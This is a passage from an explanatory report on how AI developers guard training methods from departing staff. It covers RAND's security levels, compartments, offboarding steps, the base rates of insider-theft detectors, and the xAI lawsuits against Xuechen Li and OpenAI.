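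**ISL3** formalizes the rule by giving each compartment a code name, an access list and its own NDA. Software enforces the list, so a manager can't let someone in as a favour. (An overview in the report places the lists at ISL2, but the detailed benchmarks place them at ISL3.) Someone inside the training compartment writes Dr. Chen's summary and sends it through a channel that records the transfer. The transfer triggers an alert because the two compartments have never exchanged information before. These records would make it obvious if an employee asked one compartment after another for material.

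AI tools can undermine these limits. A coding assistant with access to all of a company's code may suggest part of the training team's method to someone on the data team. To prevent this, the assistant must have no more access than the person using it. Open offices are also a problem. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite a 2016 experiment at 46 companies in which 91 per cent of testers' attempts to obtain sensitive information just by looking around succeeded.

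At **ISL4**, each compartment has its own encryption keys, so breaking into one doesn't give access to the others. Two people must approve Dr. Chen's summary, which carries a hidden mark that identifies her copy. The operating system labels any document she makes from the summary and restricts where she can send that document. The company may circulate slightly different versions of a recipe to find out who leaks it, though a researcher could waste an experiment by relying on an altered setting. Staff need approval for some foreign travel, and those who know the most sensitive methods must report relationships that could expose them to pressure.

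**ISL5** limits each person with access to the most sensitive methods to one compartment. Dr. Chen doesn't know who works on the training recipe, and the people who do can't discuss it outside their own secure building. She receives her summary on a physical drive that two people hand over together. Anyone who changes compartments may have to wait out a cooling-off period first. Access may require government-style clearance within one country's system. Remote work is forbidden, and some staff might have to live on site. Clearances and buildings can take years to arrange, so a company that may want ISL5 has to start early.

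Moving to a higher level does not always add much protection when staff leave. Separate encryption keys at ISL4 protect against hackers and employees who try to copy another team's files, but they don't limit what someone has legitimately learned. The important steps for limiting what departing staff know are keeping the lists short at ISL2 and ISL3 and, at ISL5, preventing anyone from collecting secrets by moving between teams.

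### One method and three teams

Dr. Chen's company has only two teams. Adding a third team and making the method more specific helps show what compartments protect and what their drawbacks are. Suppose a developer finds that it can halve the cost of training by using a small helper model to check each piece of data and skipping any piece the main model already predicts well.

The training team has 12 people who built the method and run it. The data team has 15 people who collect and clean the data, and the evaluation team has 10 who test finished models. The developer could divide the knowledge like this:

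| Team | The idea | The code | The results | What a leaver could reconstruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | All of it | All of it | All of them | The whole method, and which versions failed |
| Data | None officially | None | How much each type of data helps | A decent guess at the idea, but not the details |
| Evaluation | None | None | Test scores for finished models | Almost nothing about the method |

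It is hard to tell the training team any less about a method, because an engineer who repairs the code has to read it, and anyone who reads it will understand the idea. Someone can also know the idea without the code, and that may be enough for a rival with good engineers, who would then need to work out the settings themselves.

The method is hardest to hide from the data team, whose members see that repetitive web pages score badly and unusual material scores well. A clever member will probably guess why. A rival who hired that person would learn that skipping familiar data works well enough for a leading developer to use it, which could save the rival a good deal of doubt and some failed experiments. Reporting the results in broader categories would reveal less, but it would also make them less useful for choosing data.

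Under the earlier assumption, each person who knows a secret has a 5 per cent chance of leaving with it in a given year. If all 37 people know the method, the chance that at least one takes it to a rival within a year is 85 per cent. Limiting the method to the training team lowers that chance to 46 per cent. If the developer replaces people who leave, the limit also raises the average wait until the first such departure from about six months to about 19 and a half.

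The compartment mostly delays the leak, and the value of that delay depends on how soon competitors would find the method themselves. If they are likely to find it within a year, the compartment raises the developer's chance of keeping it from leaking for that year from 15 to 54 per cent. If the method would otherwise stay unique for five years, somebody will almost certainly take it long before then, even with the compartment.

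The developer also loses help from staff who could otherwise spot problems with the method. Badly garbled documents are hard to predict, so the helper model scores them as valuable and the main model trains on them more. A data researcher who could read the code might notice this in the first week, but one who sees only the scores could conclude that the garbled documents are excellent and look for more. Similarly, evaluators may find that the new model has become worse at easy questions without knowing that its training skipped easy material.

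One remedy is to admit a single data researcher to the training compartment. With 13 people instead of 12, the average wait for a leak falls from 19.5 months to 18, a small loss in exchange for catching that kind of mistake. But every team can make the same argument for one more person, and 10 exceptions would cut the wait to less than 11 months. Somebody has to refuse the later requests, even though each looks as reasonable as the first. Under the economic models of limited sharing discussed earlier, each new member may also need extra pay to stay, which is another reason for the developer to refuse.

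### OpenAI's reported rules

In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had tightened its controls on sensitive information and its vetting of staff, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025). The newspaper relied on unnamed people close to the company. Several other outlets covered the story, but they appear to draw on the same reporting, so they don't independently confirm it.

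The most specific claim is about o1, an early reasoning model that OpenAI code-named Strawberry. TechRadar's *OpenAI is reportedly upping security following rumored foreign threats*, which cites TechCrunch, says that only pre-approved staff could discuss the model in shared parts of the office. The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security* calls this practice "information tenting". The practice resembles the named lists at ISL3. OpenAI also reportedly kept some systems offline and introduced fingerprint scans, which are closer to ISL4. These reports provide far too little evidence to show that OpenAI had reached either level.

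The reports also contain rare evidence of how such limits affect work. According to SiliconANGLE, one of the unnamed people said that staff had access to everything or nothing, and that work across teams became slower. OpenAI later loosened the arrangement. An all-or-nothing rule is simple to enforce, but it doesn't suit someone like Dr. Chen, who needs one result and not the full method. Her company's use of summaries would address this, as long as someone inside the compartment has time to write them.

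According to OODA Loop's *OpenAI clamps down on security after foreign spying threats*, OpenAI had been tightening security since 2024 and moved faster after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a rival model in January 2025. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distillation, or training a model on another model's answers. Restricting what staff know is an odd response to distillation, which requires only access to the product. It makes more sense if the episode convinced OpenAI that competitors were closer than it had thought.

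Other developers' arrangements are harder to judge. xAI's lawsuit and the reported break-in at Anthropic's Slack hint at broad access, but neither account describes which staff at those companies can see which methods now. The reports about OpenAI are more than a year old, and its rules may well have changed again.

### The dispute over lost productivity

RAND's experts largely agreed about ISL1 and ISL2, and about the need for compartments. They disagreed about measures that would make research noticeably slower or less pleasant. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, experts who wanted strict controls and those who worried about the burden on research generally accepted that the security need was real and that the burden would be heavy, but they differed over whether the protection was worth it.

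The experts' professional backgrounds seem to have influenced some of their views. Several from ordinary cybersecurity doubted that soundproof rooms and shielding against stray radio signals were necessary or good value, while most of those from intelligence work thought them essential against hostile states. Intelligence specialists have seen what states can do, but they may also be used to employers that can accept slow work, whereas an AI developer can lose its lead to a faster competitor.

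The main argument for strict limits is that a single leak can be very expensive. The recipe in RAND's example is worth hundreds of millions of dollars in computing power. Compartments also limit the damage from an employee planted by a foreign government, who could otherwise browse the company's research freely.

But much research progress comes from combining ideas. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues themselves say that confining people to one compartment is particularly hard in AI, because researchers often need to combine work from several areas. City AM's *OpenAI’s security crackdown signals new AI battle* argues that the more a company locks down a model, the fewer people can improve it. This claim is hard to dispute, though it comes from newspaper commentary rather than a study. The article also links tighter vetting to concerns about xenophobia, in an industry where many of the most skilled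 staff are of Asian descent. Limiting the best methods to people cleared by one government would exclude many of these staff.

The disagreement depends on how much compartments slow research, as a rough calculation shows. In the example of three teams, compartments reduced the chance of a leak within a year by 39 percentage points. If a leak gives a rival the equivalent of eight months' progress, that reduction saves the developer about three months of its lead on average. If the rules slow its research by 10 per cent, it loses about 1.2 months a year, so the compartments are worthwhile. If they slow it by 25 per cent, it loses three months, which cancels almost all of the benefit.

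This probably overstates the value of compartments, because slower research sets the developer back against every competitor, while a leak helps only the one that receives it. On the other hand, the same rules can protect several of a developer's secrets. Compartments could easily help or hurt the developer overall, and the experts had no data to settle the question. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues did not measure whether any of their levels reduces leaks, or how much each slows research. They say their benchmarks represent the centre of expert opinion.

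A developer could collect some of this evidence itself by recording how long people wait for information from another compartment, how often a request turns out to have been unnecessary, and how often two teams unknowingly run the same experiment. Leaks are much harder to count, so the company risks relaxing its rules only because it sees the delays every week but never sees the leaks that the rules prevented.

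### Safety problems behind closed doors

Secrecy can also stop colleagues from noticing that a method is dangerous. Suppose the helper model in the earlier example classifies examples of refusing weapons requests as already learned, and training starts to skip them. The finished model then refuses such requests less reliably. The evaluators may catch this in their tests, but they won't know where to look if they don't know how the method works. The training team knows how it works, but its members were hired to make training cheaper and may not think about refusals at all.

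Brass-Gershovich and colleagues partly address this at ISL2, where they expect developers to let staff report "security concerns", including abuses by insiders, without fear of reprisal. This clearly covers someone who sees a manager ignoring the access rules. It may not cover someone who thinks a training method is making a model unsafe, because nobody has broken into anything or misused their access. A reporting channel also does not help if the only people who could recognise the problem are outside the compartment.

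The NDAs at ISL3 could further discourage staff from raising safety concerns. They set out specific consequences for sharing information across compartments, so an engineer who asks a safety researcher for a second opinion may be breaking the rules. Whistleblower laws may protect some disclosures, but an engineer with a vague worry is more likely to ask a colleague than to consult a lawyer. The developer could write an exception into each agreement that lets staff take safety concerns, with whatever technical detail they need, to a named group of reviewers.

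Better still, each compartment could include a safety reviewer from the start, who would read the method before anyone uses it on a large model. In the example, this would add one person to a group of 12. A reviewer who covers several compartments would be more likely to notice when two harmless methods are dangerous in combination. But that person would also know more of the company's secrets than almost anyone else, so their departure would be especially damaging. ISL5 would not allow one reviewer to cover several of the most sensitive compartments, because nobody may belong to more than one.

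## Spotting copying and closing access when someone leaves

When a researcher resigns, the developer has a few days or weeks to find out whether they copied anything and to close their access. It can still look through their recent file transfers, collect their laptop and ask them questions, all of which becomes harder once they work for someone else. Offboarding covers the steps that end an employee's access and record their duties when they leave. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include structured offboarding at ISL2 and refer readers to a catalogue of security controls from the US government's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST tells organisations to disable access, withdraw passwords and keys, hold an exit interview and recover property, but lets them decide how quickly.

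### From routine monitoring to the last log review

RAND lists the parts of offboarding without a timetable. For an employee who resigns and works a notice period, one sensible order is:

| When | Step | Who decides | If too early | If too late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before notice | Monitor unusual transfers | Head of security, within limits that lawyers approve | Security watches people it has no reason to suspect | Files leave unnoticed |
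| Day of notice | Check transfers over recent months | Security, once personnel staff report the resignation | Acting on a rumour exposes a private job search | The person has gone before anyone asks questions |
| Same day | Reduce access to what the handover needs | Manager and security together | Colleagues lose help with unfinished work | The person can copy more |
| Final week | Exit interview | Personnel staff, with someone who knows the project | The interviewer has no log results to ask about | The person no longer has to attend |
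| Last day | Collect devices | IT staff | The person cannot finish the handover | The person has time to copy or erase files |
| Last day, at a fixed hour | Close accounts and replace keys | IT staff, on instructions from personnel | Running jobs fail | The person can still log in from home |
| Last day, after the checks | Signed declaration | Lawyers | The person signs before returning everything | The person has little reason to sign |
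| Next three months | Review the logs again | Security | Some records have not arrived | A rival may already be using the files |

At ISL3, RAND recommends data-loss prevention software, which monitors the ways files can leave and can block a transfer or hold it for review. It also recommends software that learns each person's normal behaviour. For example, if an engineer usually opens 40 files a day from two projects, opening 900 files from six projects in one day would trigger an alert.

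The hardest decision is probably how much access to remove on the day someone gives notice. A developer that locks everyone out as soon as they resign can lose weeks of work, and gives anyone who wants to keep files a reason to copy them before resigning. A compromise is to leave the person access to the project they are handing over and remove everything else, especially permission to read model weights. Someone who is joining a direct competitor might instead go on garden leave, a paid notice period in which they do no work and may not start another job. For dismissals, NIST suggests that organisations consider disabling a person's accounts before telling them, because someone who has just lost their job may be angry and still logged in.

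Closing an account doesn't always end access. An engineer may know passwords that a whole team shares, hold keys to a cloud service, or have programs running under another name. IT staff have to replace every key the person could have copied, and replacing one without warning can crash a training run. The developer therefore needs an up-to-date list of keys before anyone resigns. Two of RAND's measures shorten this list. At ISL3, administrators get special permissions only for a specific task and lose them automatically afterwards. At ISL4, temporary copies of research data become unreadable after a set date or when a project ends.

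Wiping a returned laptop for the next employee destroys the evidence that a later investigation would need, so IT staff should either make an exact copy of the drive first or put the laptop in storage.

The exit interview works best after security has checked the logs, because the interviewer can then ask about particular transfers. Many will have an innocent explanation, and a leaver who has forgotten about an old work folder at home can return it without facing an accusation. The interviewer should also be fairly specific about what stays secret. A reminder to protect "confidential information" doesn't help a researcher decide whether they may mention a data-cleaning trick at their next job. But a written list of the company's best tricks would be very useful to a rival, so someone who knows the project should go over the details in person.

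A signed declaration makes it harder for someone who leaves to claim later that they misunderstood their duties, though it can't stop them from copying files. If the declaration turns out to be false, it may also give the developer an additional claim in court. Lawyers should therefore ask for it last, once the person has had a chance to return everything.

### When people copy files

Steps that begin when an employee gives notice cannot prevent earlier copying. Employees choose when to resign, so someone who intends to take files can copy them weeks beforehand, while they still have full access and the developer often doesn't know they plan to leave. The developer can discover this afterwards only if it kept the logs, and can prevent it only with controls that apply to all staff all the time.

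The best-known evidence on when insiders steal intellectual property comes from Carnegie Mellon University's CERT programme, which began collecting cases of insider crime in 2001. By 2011 its researchers had found that many insiders who stole intellectual property took at least some of it within 30 days of leaving. They recommended monitoring departing staff more closely during that period.

This finding is old and probably exaggerates how closely theft clusters around departure. It covers only discovered thefts, and employers look hardest at people who have just left. For example, if only half of all thefts happened in the last 30 days, and employers detected 60 per cent of those but only 10 per cent of earlier ones, they would find 30 late thefts and 5 early ones out of every 100. Late thefts would then make up 86 per cent of known cases.

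Newer figures come mostly from companies that sell monitoring software. One of them, Cyberhaven, reported in 2022 that suspicious transfers rose in the weeks before employees gave notice. That is a good reason to review transfers made before the resignation date as well. But the rise does not necessarily mean more theft, because people who are about to leave also retrieve personal files such as payslips and family photos.

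How long before leaving engineers start copying files varies widely. xAI says that its engineer copied files three days before he resigned. Waymo, Google's self-driving car company, said in a 2017 lawsuit that an engineer had downloaded about 14,000 files about six weeks before he left; he later pleaded guilty to stealing one trade secret. According to American prosecutors, another Google engineer began copying AI files more than a year and a half before he resigned. A review of each engineer's last 30 days would have covered only the xAI case, and a 90-day review would also have covered Waymo's.

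Storing logs for two years is cheap compared with training a model, so a developer has little reason to keep only a month of them. Searching them all closely for every leaver costs more. A developer could search the last 90 days for every leaver and go back further for those who could read the weights or the most valuable research. RAND's ISL4 also includes mandatory holidays and job rotation for people with high-level access. Someone else then does their work for a while and may notice something odd, even if the person has no plans to leave.

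### False alarms

Suppose a developer has 1,000 staff, five of whom steal files in a given year. It buys a detector that catches 80 per cent of thieves and wrongly flags 2 per cent of everyone else. The detector finds four of the five thieves, but it also flags about 20 of the 995 honest employees. The share of flagged people who are thieves is

(0.005 × 0.8) / (0.005 × 0.8 + 0.995 × 0.02) = 0.17

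so only about one in six has stolen anything. A detector that sounds very accurate is wrong about most of the people it flags because honest employees outnumber thieves by 199 to one. If there is only one thief a year, which is quite possible, about one in 26 of the flagged people is guilty.

These figures also assume that the detector judges each person once a year, but real monitoring runs continuously. If it wrongly flagged 2 per cent of honest employees every week, it would produce about 1,035 false alarms a year. At three hours each, investigating them would occupy nearly two people full time. If the alarms fell at random, 65 per cent of honest employees would trigger at least one in a year. In practice, the same people would probably trigger them repeatedly, because some jobs, such as an engineer's, can involve moving large datasets between servers. To limit false alarms to 20 a year,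 the detector could wrongly flag only about one in 2,600 honest employees each week.

A developer can improve these odds by focusing on people who are leaving. At the rate estimated for OpenAI in 2025, about 180 of the 1,000 employees leave each year. If four of the five thieves are among them, the same detector, applied once to each leaver's recent transfers, catches 3.2 thieves on average and flags about 3.5 honest people. Roughly half the people flagged are then thieves. But this review misses the fifth thief, who stays in the job, and it detects the other thefts only after they have happened.

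A second check also helps. Suppose an investigator looks at where the files went, and this check keeps 90 per cent of the thieves on the list and clears 90 per cent of the honest staff. The original 24 alarms would fall to about 3.6 thieves and 2 innocent people. The second check helps less if both checks respond to the same thing. Someone preparing a handover opens many old files and also sends them to unusual places, so they may fail both checks for an innocent reason.

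Developers can't look up a detector's success rate, because the thefts it misses don't appear in any record. They can roughly estimate it by running the same kind of dummy-file tests they use for the weights and counting how many attempts the detector flags. False alarms are much easier to measure, so a manager under pressure to reduce them may raise the alert threshold without realising how many thefts the detector will then miss.

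### Privacy and unequal suspicion

Most flagged employees are flagged by mistake, but the alarm could still damage their careers. A manager who hears that security is investigating someone may hesitate to promote them, even if the investigation finds nothing. A company can reduce this risk by withholding the employee's name from the investigator at first and telling the manager only if the evidence holds up in a second check. It can also delete the record of a false alarm after a fixed time.

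Monitoring gets far more intrusive at higher security levels. RAND's ISL4 includes searches of bags and clothing as people leave secure rooms, and an insider-risk programme that combines records of building entry, travel and unusual meetings with the content of staff communications. Such a programme could reveal someone's illness, relationships or search for another job. California's consumer privacy law has covered employees since 2023, so larger companies there have to tell staff what kinds of personal information they collect. Telling staff may also deter some thefts, although a careful thief can learn from it what to avoid.

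Whistleblowers are a particularly difficult case because an employee who gathers documents to show a regulator that a model is unsafe can look just like one who gathers them for a competitor. US federal law protects people who reveal a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected legal violation. The communications monitoring at ISL4 could also expose staff who use the internal reporting channels that RAND wants developers to protect. A developer could require someone outside the research managers' chain of command to approve any search of an employee's messages.

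Security staff may also be tempted to watch some nationalities more closely, especially if they worry about foreign governments. Suppose 300 of the 1,000 employees come from one country and are watched more closely than the rest, and one in 200 people in each group is a thief. If monitoring catches 95 per cent of thieves among the 300 but only 60 per cent among the other 700, the company will find, on average, 1.4 thieves in the smaller group and 2.1 in the larger one. The smaller group's theft rate will appear almost 60 per cent higher, which seems to justify the extra monitoring that produced the difference. Honest people in that group will also face more false alarms. In the United States, treating employees differently because of their national origin is also generally illegal.

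Basing extra monitoring on what a person can access is fairer and easier to defend. Everyone who can read the weights can face the same rules, wherever they come from. RAND's ISL3 also includes random spot checks of workspaces and devices, which at least spread the inconvenience evenly. Such rules still won't feel neutral if investigators treat one engineer's upload as a mistake and the same upload by another as espionage, so it is worth comparing how often alarms lead to a full investigation for each group.

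### xAI's case against Xuechen Li

xAI's lawsuit against its former engineer Xuechen Li gives unusually exact dates for an alleged theft. They come from xAI's *Complaint* (2025), which it filed on 28 August, so they are one side's account.

| Date in 2025 | What xAI alleges | Control that could have acted | In RAND's levels? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 and 25 July | Li received about $7 million from two sales of xAI shares | Delayed or staged payment | No |
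| 25 July | He copied confidential files from his work laptop to personal storage | Software that blocks the transfer | ISL3 |
| 28 July | He resigned, having already accepted a job at OpenAI | A review of his recent transfers | No |
| 1 August | On his last day, he signed a declaration that he had returned all company documents | A check of his personal accounts before he signed | Partly, at ISL2 |
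| 11 August | xAI found the copying in a routine log review | An automatic alert on 25 July | ISL3 |

The share sales alone would have been a weak warning, because many employees sell shares and stay. xAI says it arranged the second sale because it valued Li and wanted to keep him. Paying him in stages, like other retention pay, would not have protected the files if he already intended to take them.

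The best opportunity to prevent a loss was on 25 July. xAI had security software that it says was designed to detect and prevent exfiltration, but by xAI's account the files still reached Li's personal storage. A cap on outgoing data would not have helped, because documents and code are too small to trigger it.

The 25th was a Friday, and Li resigned the following Monday, so even a prompt daily review might have found the transfer only on the day he gave notice. But he worked until Friday of that week, which left four days to search his recent transfers, question him and restrict his access. A search of just the previous week's transfers would have covered the date of the alleged copying.

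xAI says instead that it relied on Li's declaration and let him leave without further investigation. Its standard contract already allowed it to ask for access to a departing employee's personal systems, to check that they had deleted its information. Using that right for every leaver would be intrusive and slow. Using it for an early engineer with access across the company's technology, who was about to join a direct competitor, seems much easier to justify. (xAI may not have known then where he was going.)

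xAI found the transfer on 11 August and sent Li a letter that day demanding the files. According to xAI, he then changed the password to the main account that held them. A week later he agreed to let experts search his devices and accounts, but xAI says that he did not provide the new password and that his lawyer said Li could not remember it. An employer that suspects theft must either contact the person immediately, which may prompt them to hide or destroy evidence, or ask a court for help first, which leaves the files outside the employer's control for longer.

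### What Li reportedly admitted and what the court found

xAI says that Li admitted taking its files and trying to hide it, at meetings on 14 and 15 August with his lawyer present and in a handwritten statement. This is considerably stronger than an ordinary accusation, but it is still xAI's report of what he said. He did not respond when SF Standard asked for comment. xAI reports no admission that he gave the files to OpenAI or anyone else.

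On 2 September 2025, Judge Rita Lin granted a temporary restraining order, which restricts what someone may do until the court can hold a fuller hearing. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2025) gave Li three business days to hand over his personal devices and online accounts for up to 14 days, return any paper documents and list every place where he had kept xAI's information. The judge also barred him from working on generative AI at OpenAI or any other competitor, or discussing the subject with a competitor's staff, until xAI had confirmed that its files were deleted.

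The judge found that xAI had enough evidence for a temporary order. The written order doesn't include a finding that xAI was likely to win its trade secret claim against Li, although a law firm's commentary, Beck Reed Riden's *xAI Files Amended Complaint Against OpenAI*, reads it that way. Federal judges in California can grant such orders when a case raises serious questions but the likely winner is unclear. Li's lawyer had also conceded at the hearing that an order would follow, according to Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025). The order is therefore weak evidence about the facts, which nobody had yet tested at trial.

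Bloomberg Law also reported a criminal investigation. Li's lawyer was worried that parts of the order could force Li to incriminate himself, so the judge gave Li one day to identify any demands for information or devices that he refused on that ground. The bans on using xAI's files and on working for competitors still applied. This is another reason for a developer to investigate early, since an employee may answer questions and return files voluntarily at an exit interview but has good reason to say nothing once they face possible prosecution.

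The order was due to expire on 7 October 2025 unless the court extended it. No trial verdict against Li appears to be public, so xAI's claim that he stole its trade secrets remains unproven. In February, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026) described him as an engineer who had "intended to join" OpenAI. South China Morning Post's *US judge dismisses Musk’s xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that a judge dismissed xAI's separate suit against OpenAI in June because xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced Li to steal secrets. The ruling did not decide whether Li took them.

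### Comparing the case with RAND's exit measures

xAI's paperwork covered most of what RAND recommends for departures at ISL2. Its contracts required departing staff to return documents and delete copies, and the declaration reminded Li of his continuing duties. RAND asks for "confirmation of data return or deletion from personal accounts", but does not explain what counts as confirmation. A company working through a checklist would accept the departing employee's signature, even though that employee is the person it needs to check.

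RAND's offboarding measures also do not include a review of the leaver's recent activity. The software it recommends at ISL3 should raise an alert when a transfer happens, and a later review is less necessary if somebody reads that alert. But a transfer that looked ordinary at the time can look suspicious once the person who made it resigns. A review at that point takes an investigator a few hours and would be a useful addition to ISL2.

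The file tracking RAND recommends at ISL4 would make it harder to hide copying in the way xAI alleges Li did. RAND also recommends keeping the most important logs on storage that nobody can overwrite. xAI found the transfer despite Li's alleged attempts to hide it, so at least some of its records evidently survived. Searching his bag at the door would not have stopped the transfer, because the files allegedly left over the internet.

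xAI discovered the copying 17 days after it allegedly happened and eight days before Li was due to start at OpenAI. A monthly log review could easily have missed that date.

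## Enforcing secrecy when staff join a rival

Once a former employee has started work at a rival, the developer can no longer close their accounts or question them at an exit interview. It has to rely on promises the employee made earlier, and on the courts. If both companies are in the same country, it has five main tools:

| Tool | What the developer must show | How fast it works | What it cannot undo |
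|---|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality agreement | The employee disclosed or used something the agreement covers | Binds from the day of signing, but damages can take years | A disclosure that has already happened |
| Trade secret suit | It had a secret, took reasonable steps to protect it, and the person or company it is suing wrongly acquired, disclosed or used it | Often more than a year to reach trial | What the rival's staff have learned |
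| Early injunction (a court order before trial) | A strong enough case, and harm that money could not repair | Days to months | Use of the secret before the order |
| Non-compete | A valid clause, no wider than the law allows | From the last day of work, if the employee complies | Copying before departure |
| Garden leave | A right in the contract to keep the employee away from work, on pay | From the day it begins | Anything the employee still remembers when it ends |

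A confidentiality agreement costs little and can last for years, but it binds only the person who signed it. An engineer who gives a rival a method worth hundreds of millions of dollars can't repay the loss, and the rival, which probably could, isn't a party to the agreement.

Trade secret law fills this gap because it also applies to companies that signed no agreement. Under the US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, the owner of a secret can sue a company that acquires it while knowing, or having reason to know, that someone obtained it improperly. A court can award damages for the owner's losses and the rival's gains, plus up to twice that amount if the rival acted wilfully and maliciously.

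Injunctions are much faster. Judge Rita Lin restrained the former xAI engineer Xuechen Li five days after xAI sued him. But a judge can't order an engineer to forget something, and a rival that has to stop using a method still knows that it works. The same federal law also lets judges put conditions on someone's new job only if there is evidence of threatened misappropriation, not just because of what the person knows.

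### Non-competes in California and elsewhere

A non-compete avoids most of these problems of proof, because the developer only has to show where its former employee now works. In California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, non-competes are generally void. The main exceptions concern people who sell a business or leave a partnership. Since 2024, California has also barred employers from trying to enforce a void non-compete, even if the employee signed it in another state.

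Employers have sometimes tried to get the same result through trade secret law, by arguing that a former employee whose new job closely resembles the old one will inevitably use the old employer's secrets. Courts in many states accept this argument, known as inevitable disclosure, but California's do not. *XAI V. OpenAI* (Tishler, 2026) traces the rejection to *Whyte v. Schlage Lock* (2002), in which a California appeals court reasoned that the doctrine would turn an ordinary employment agreement into a non-compete.

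A broad confidentiality agreement can fail for the same reason. In *Brown v. TGS Management* (2020), a California appeals court refused to enforce confidentiality terms so broad that they effectively barred a man from his profession. A developer is therefore better off naming the kinds of methods it wants to protect than claiming everything an employee learned at work.

No federal ban on non-competes is in force. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, adopted one in April 2024, but a judge in Texas set it aside that August, before it took effect. The commission dropped its appeal in September 2025. The rules therefore vary widely by state. Florida has allowed non-competes of up to four years for some well-paid staff since 2025.

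### Garden leave at Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind is based in London, where it has more freedom to delay an employee's move to a rival. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that the company was paying some staff in Britain not to work for competitors, for six months in some cases and up to a year for some senior researchers. Google said it used such terms selectively.

If better methods keep halving the computing power needed for training about every eight months, someone who has been on leave for six months knows methods that need about 1.7 times as much computing power as current ones, and after a year about 2.8 times as much. A rival might still want to hire that person, but mostly for their talent. Leave does less to protect knowledge that ages slowly, such as which promising ideas failed.

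Notice periods and non-competes are also unpopular. Nando de Freitas, a former DeepMind director who had moved to Microsoft, said publicly in 2025 that somebody from DeepMind contacted him every week in despair about them. Some researchers will avoid an employer that can keep them out of the field for a year.

English courts enforce a non-compete only if it protects a legitimate interest, such as trade secrets, and goes no further than reasonably necessary. In 2023 the Conservative government promised to cap non-competes at three months, without limiting garden leave, but it never passed the law. In November 2025 the Labour government published a paper with options ranging from a cap to a complete ban, and took comments until February 2026. The law does not appear to have changed yet.

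American developers use garden leave too. OpenAI's *Motion to Dismiss, or in the Alternative, to Strike* (2025) mentions that an engineer who moved from xAI to OpenAI spent time on it. But a California employer probably can't keep someone on garden leave if they resign with immediate effect.

### xAI's case against OpenAI

In the summer of 2025, eight engineers and executives left xAI, nearly all of them for OpenAI. xAI sued OpenAI on 24 September, according to Munger, Tolles & Olson (2025), the law firm that defended OpenAI. xAI claimed that OpenAI had hired these people as part of a plan to obtain xAI's secrets.

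OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss the case. At that stage a judge assumes that the facts in the complaint are true and asks whether they add up to a plausible claim. Bare assertions don't count. xAI rewrote its complaint in October, before the judge had ruled on that request, and on 24 February 2026 Judge Lin dismissed the new version, with permission to try again. These were some of the gaps:

| Former employee | What xAI alleged | What was missing |
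|---|---|---|
| Xuechen Li, engineer | He uploaded its source code to a personal cloud account | Any transfer to OpenAI, where he never started work |
| Jimmy Fraiture, engineer | He copied source code to his own device | Any use at OpenAI; by xAI's own account he deleted the code before he started there |
| Two others | They kept work chats after leaving and shared them with someone | Any sign that the recipient was OpenAI |
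| One other | After joining OpenAI, the person tried to open an xAI document about data centres | The attempt failed |
| Two others | They left for OpenAI | Any claim that they took anything |

xAI needed facts about what OpenAI had done to hold it responsible for persuading people to steal. It could show that Li and Fraiture had exchanged encrypted messages with the same recruiter around the time they copied files. But recruiters routinely contact candidates, and the messages could just as well have been about pay. Courthouse News Service's *OpenAI fends off xAi's claims of trade secret theft* (2026) quotes Lin as writing, "Notably absent are allegations about the conduct of OpenAI itself."

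xAI came closest to alleging that OpenAI had received the files when it described a link to online storage that the recruiter sent Li. The next day, it said, he uploaded xAI's source code. OpenAI replied that the link led to paperwork about pay and benefits, and pointed out that, on xAI's own account, the code went to Li's personal storage. A file in a future employee's private account has not reached the employer.

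Use of the secrets was even harder to show. An employer can be liable for what employees do with stolen secrets in the course of their work, but OpenAI withdrew Li's job offer after the restraining order against him, so he couldn't have used the files in a job there. As Tishler points out, xAI's early success against Li therefore weakened its case against OpenAI. xAI was still probably right to seek the order, because keeping the files away from a competitor mattered more than having a stronger lawsuit later.

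Lin also worried about where a looser rule would lead. In tentative reasoning before one hearing, she called part of xAI's argument "a hair's breadth away from imposing liability based on mere possession", according to Law360's *Judge Skeptical Of XAI's Claims In OpenAI Trade Secrets Suit*. If possession were enough, a company could be liable whenever a new recruit had kept files from a previous employer, even if the company knew nothing about them.

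xAI asked for six months to investigate before it filed again. Lin refused in March, saying that it should have investigated before it sued, as Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit Against OpenAI* (2026) reports. The version it then filed concentrated on Li's recruitment, and claimed that OpenAI had encouraged him to talk about his work at xAI.

On 15 June 2026 Lin dismissed the case for good. She found that asking about past projects and working out where Li would fit best were routine parts of hiring. She wrote that a different rule could expose employers to liability "any time they inquire about a candidate's past work", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026). Reuters (2026) reported in *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* that xAI had also failed to show that OpenAI's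 engineers knew Li might have revealed anything confidential. xAI had at most described what The Next Web's *OpenAI wants its legal fees from xAI, while Apple comes for OpenAI* calls "the passive receipt of information", which federal law does not treat as misappropriation.

xAI gave notice on 13 July that it was appealing the dismissal, according to MLex's *xAI appealing dismissal of trade-secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026), and no appeal decision appears to be public. OpenAI asked the same day for more than $1 million in legal fees, which a court can award when a claim is made in bad faith. Lin refused at the end of September because xAI's failed claims were not "objectively specious", as Konnath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Loses $1M Fee Award After Defeating SpaceXAI Suit*. The dismissal doesn't affect xAI's separate suit against Li. Li has denied wrongdoing, according to The Free Press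 Journal's *Elon Musk's xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI Dismissed By US Judge*.

### Proving that a rival used a secret

If xAI's suit had survived, xAI would have had to prove that its files made a difference to OpenAI's models. Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* suggests this might have been the harder task. A company that loses a customer list can see a rival calling its customers, but a developer can't see a rival's training code. Even the people who build a model struggle to say which ingredient produced which ability.

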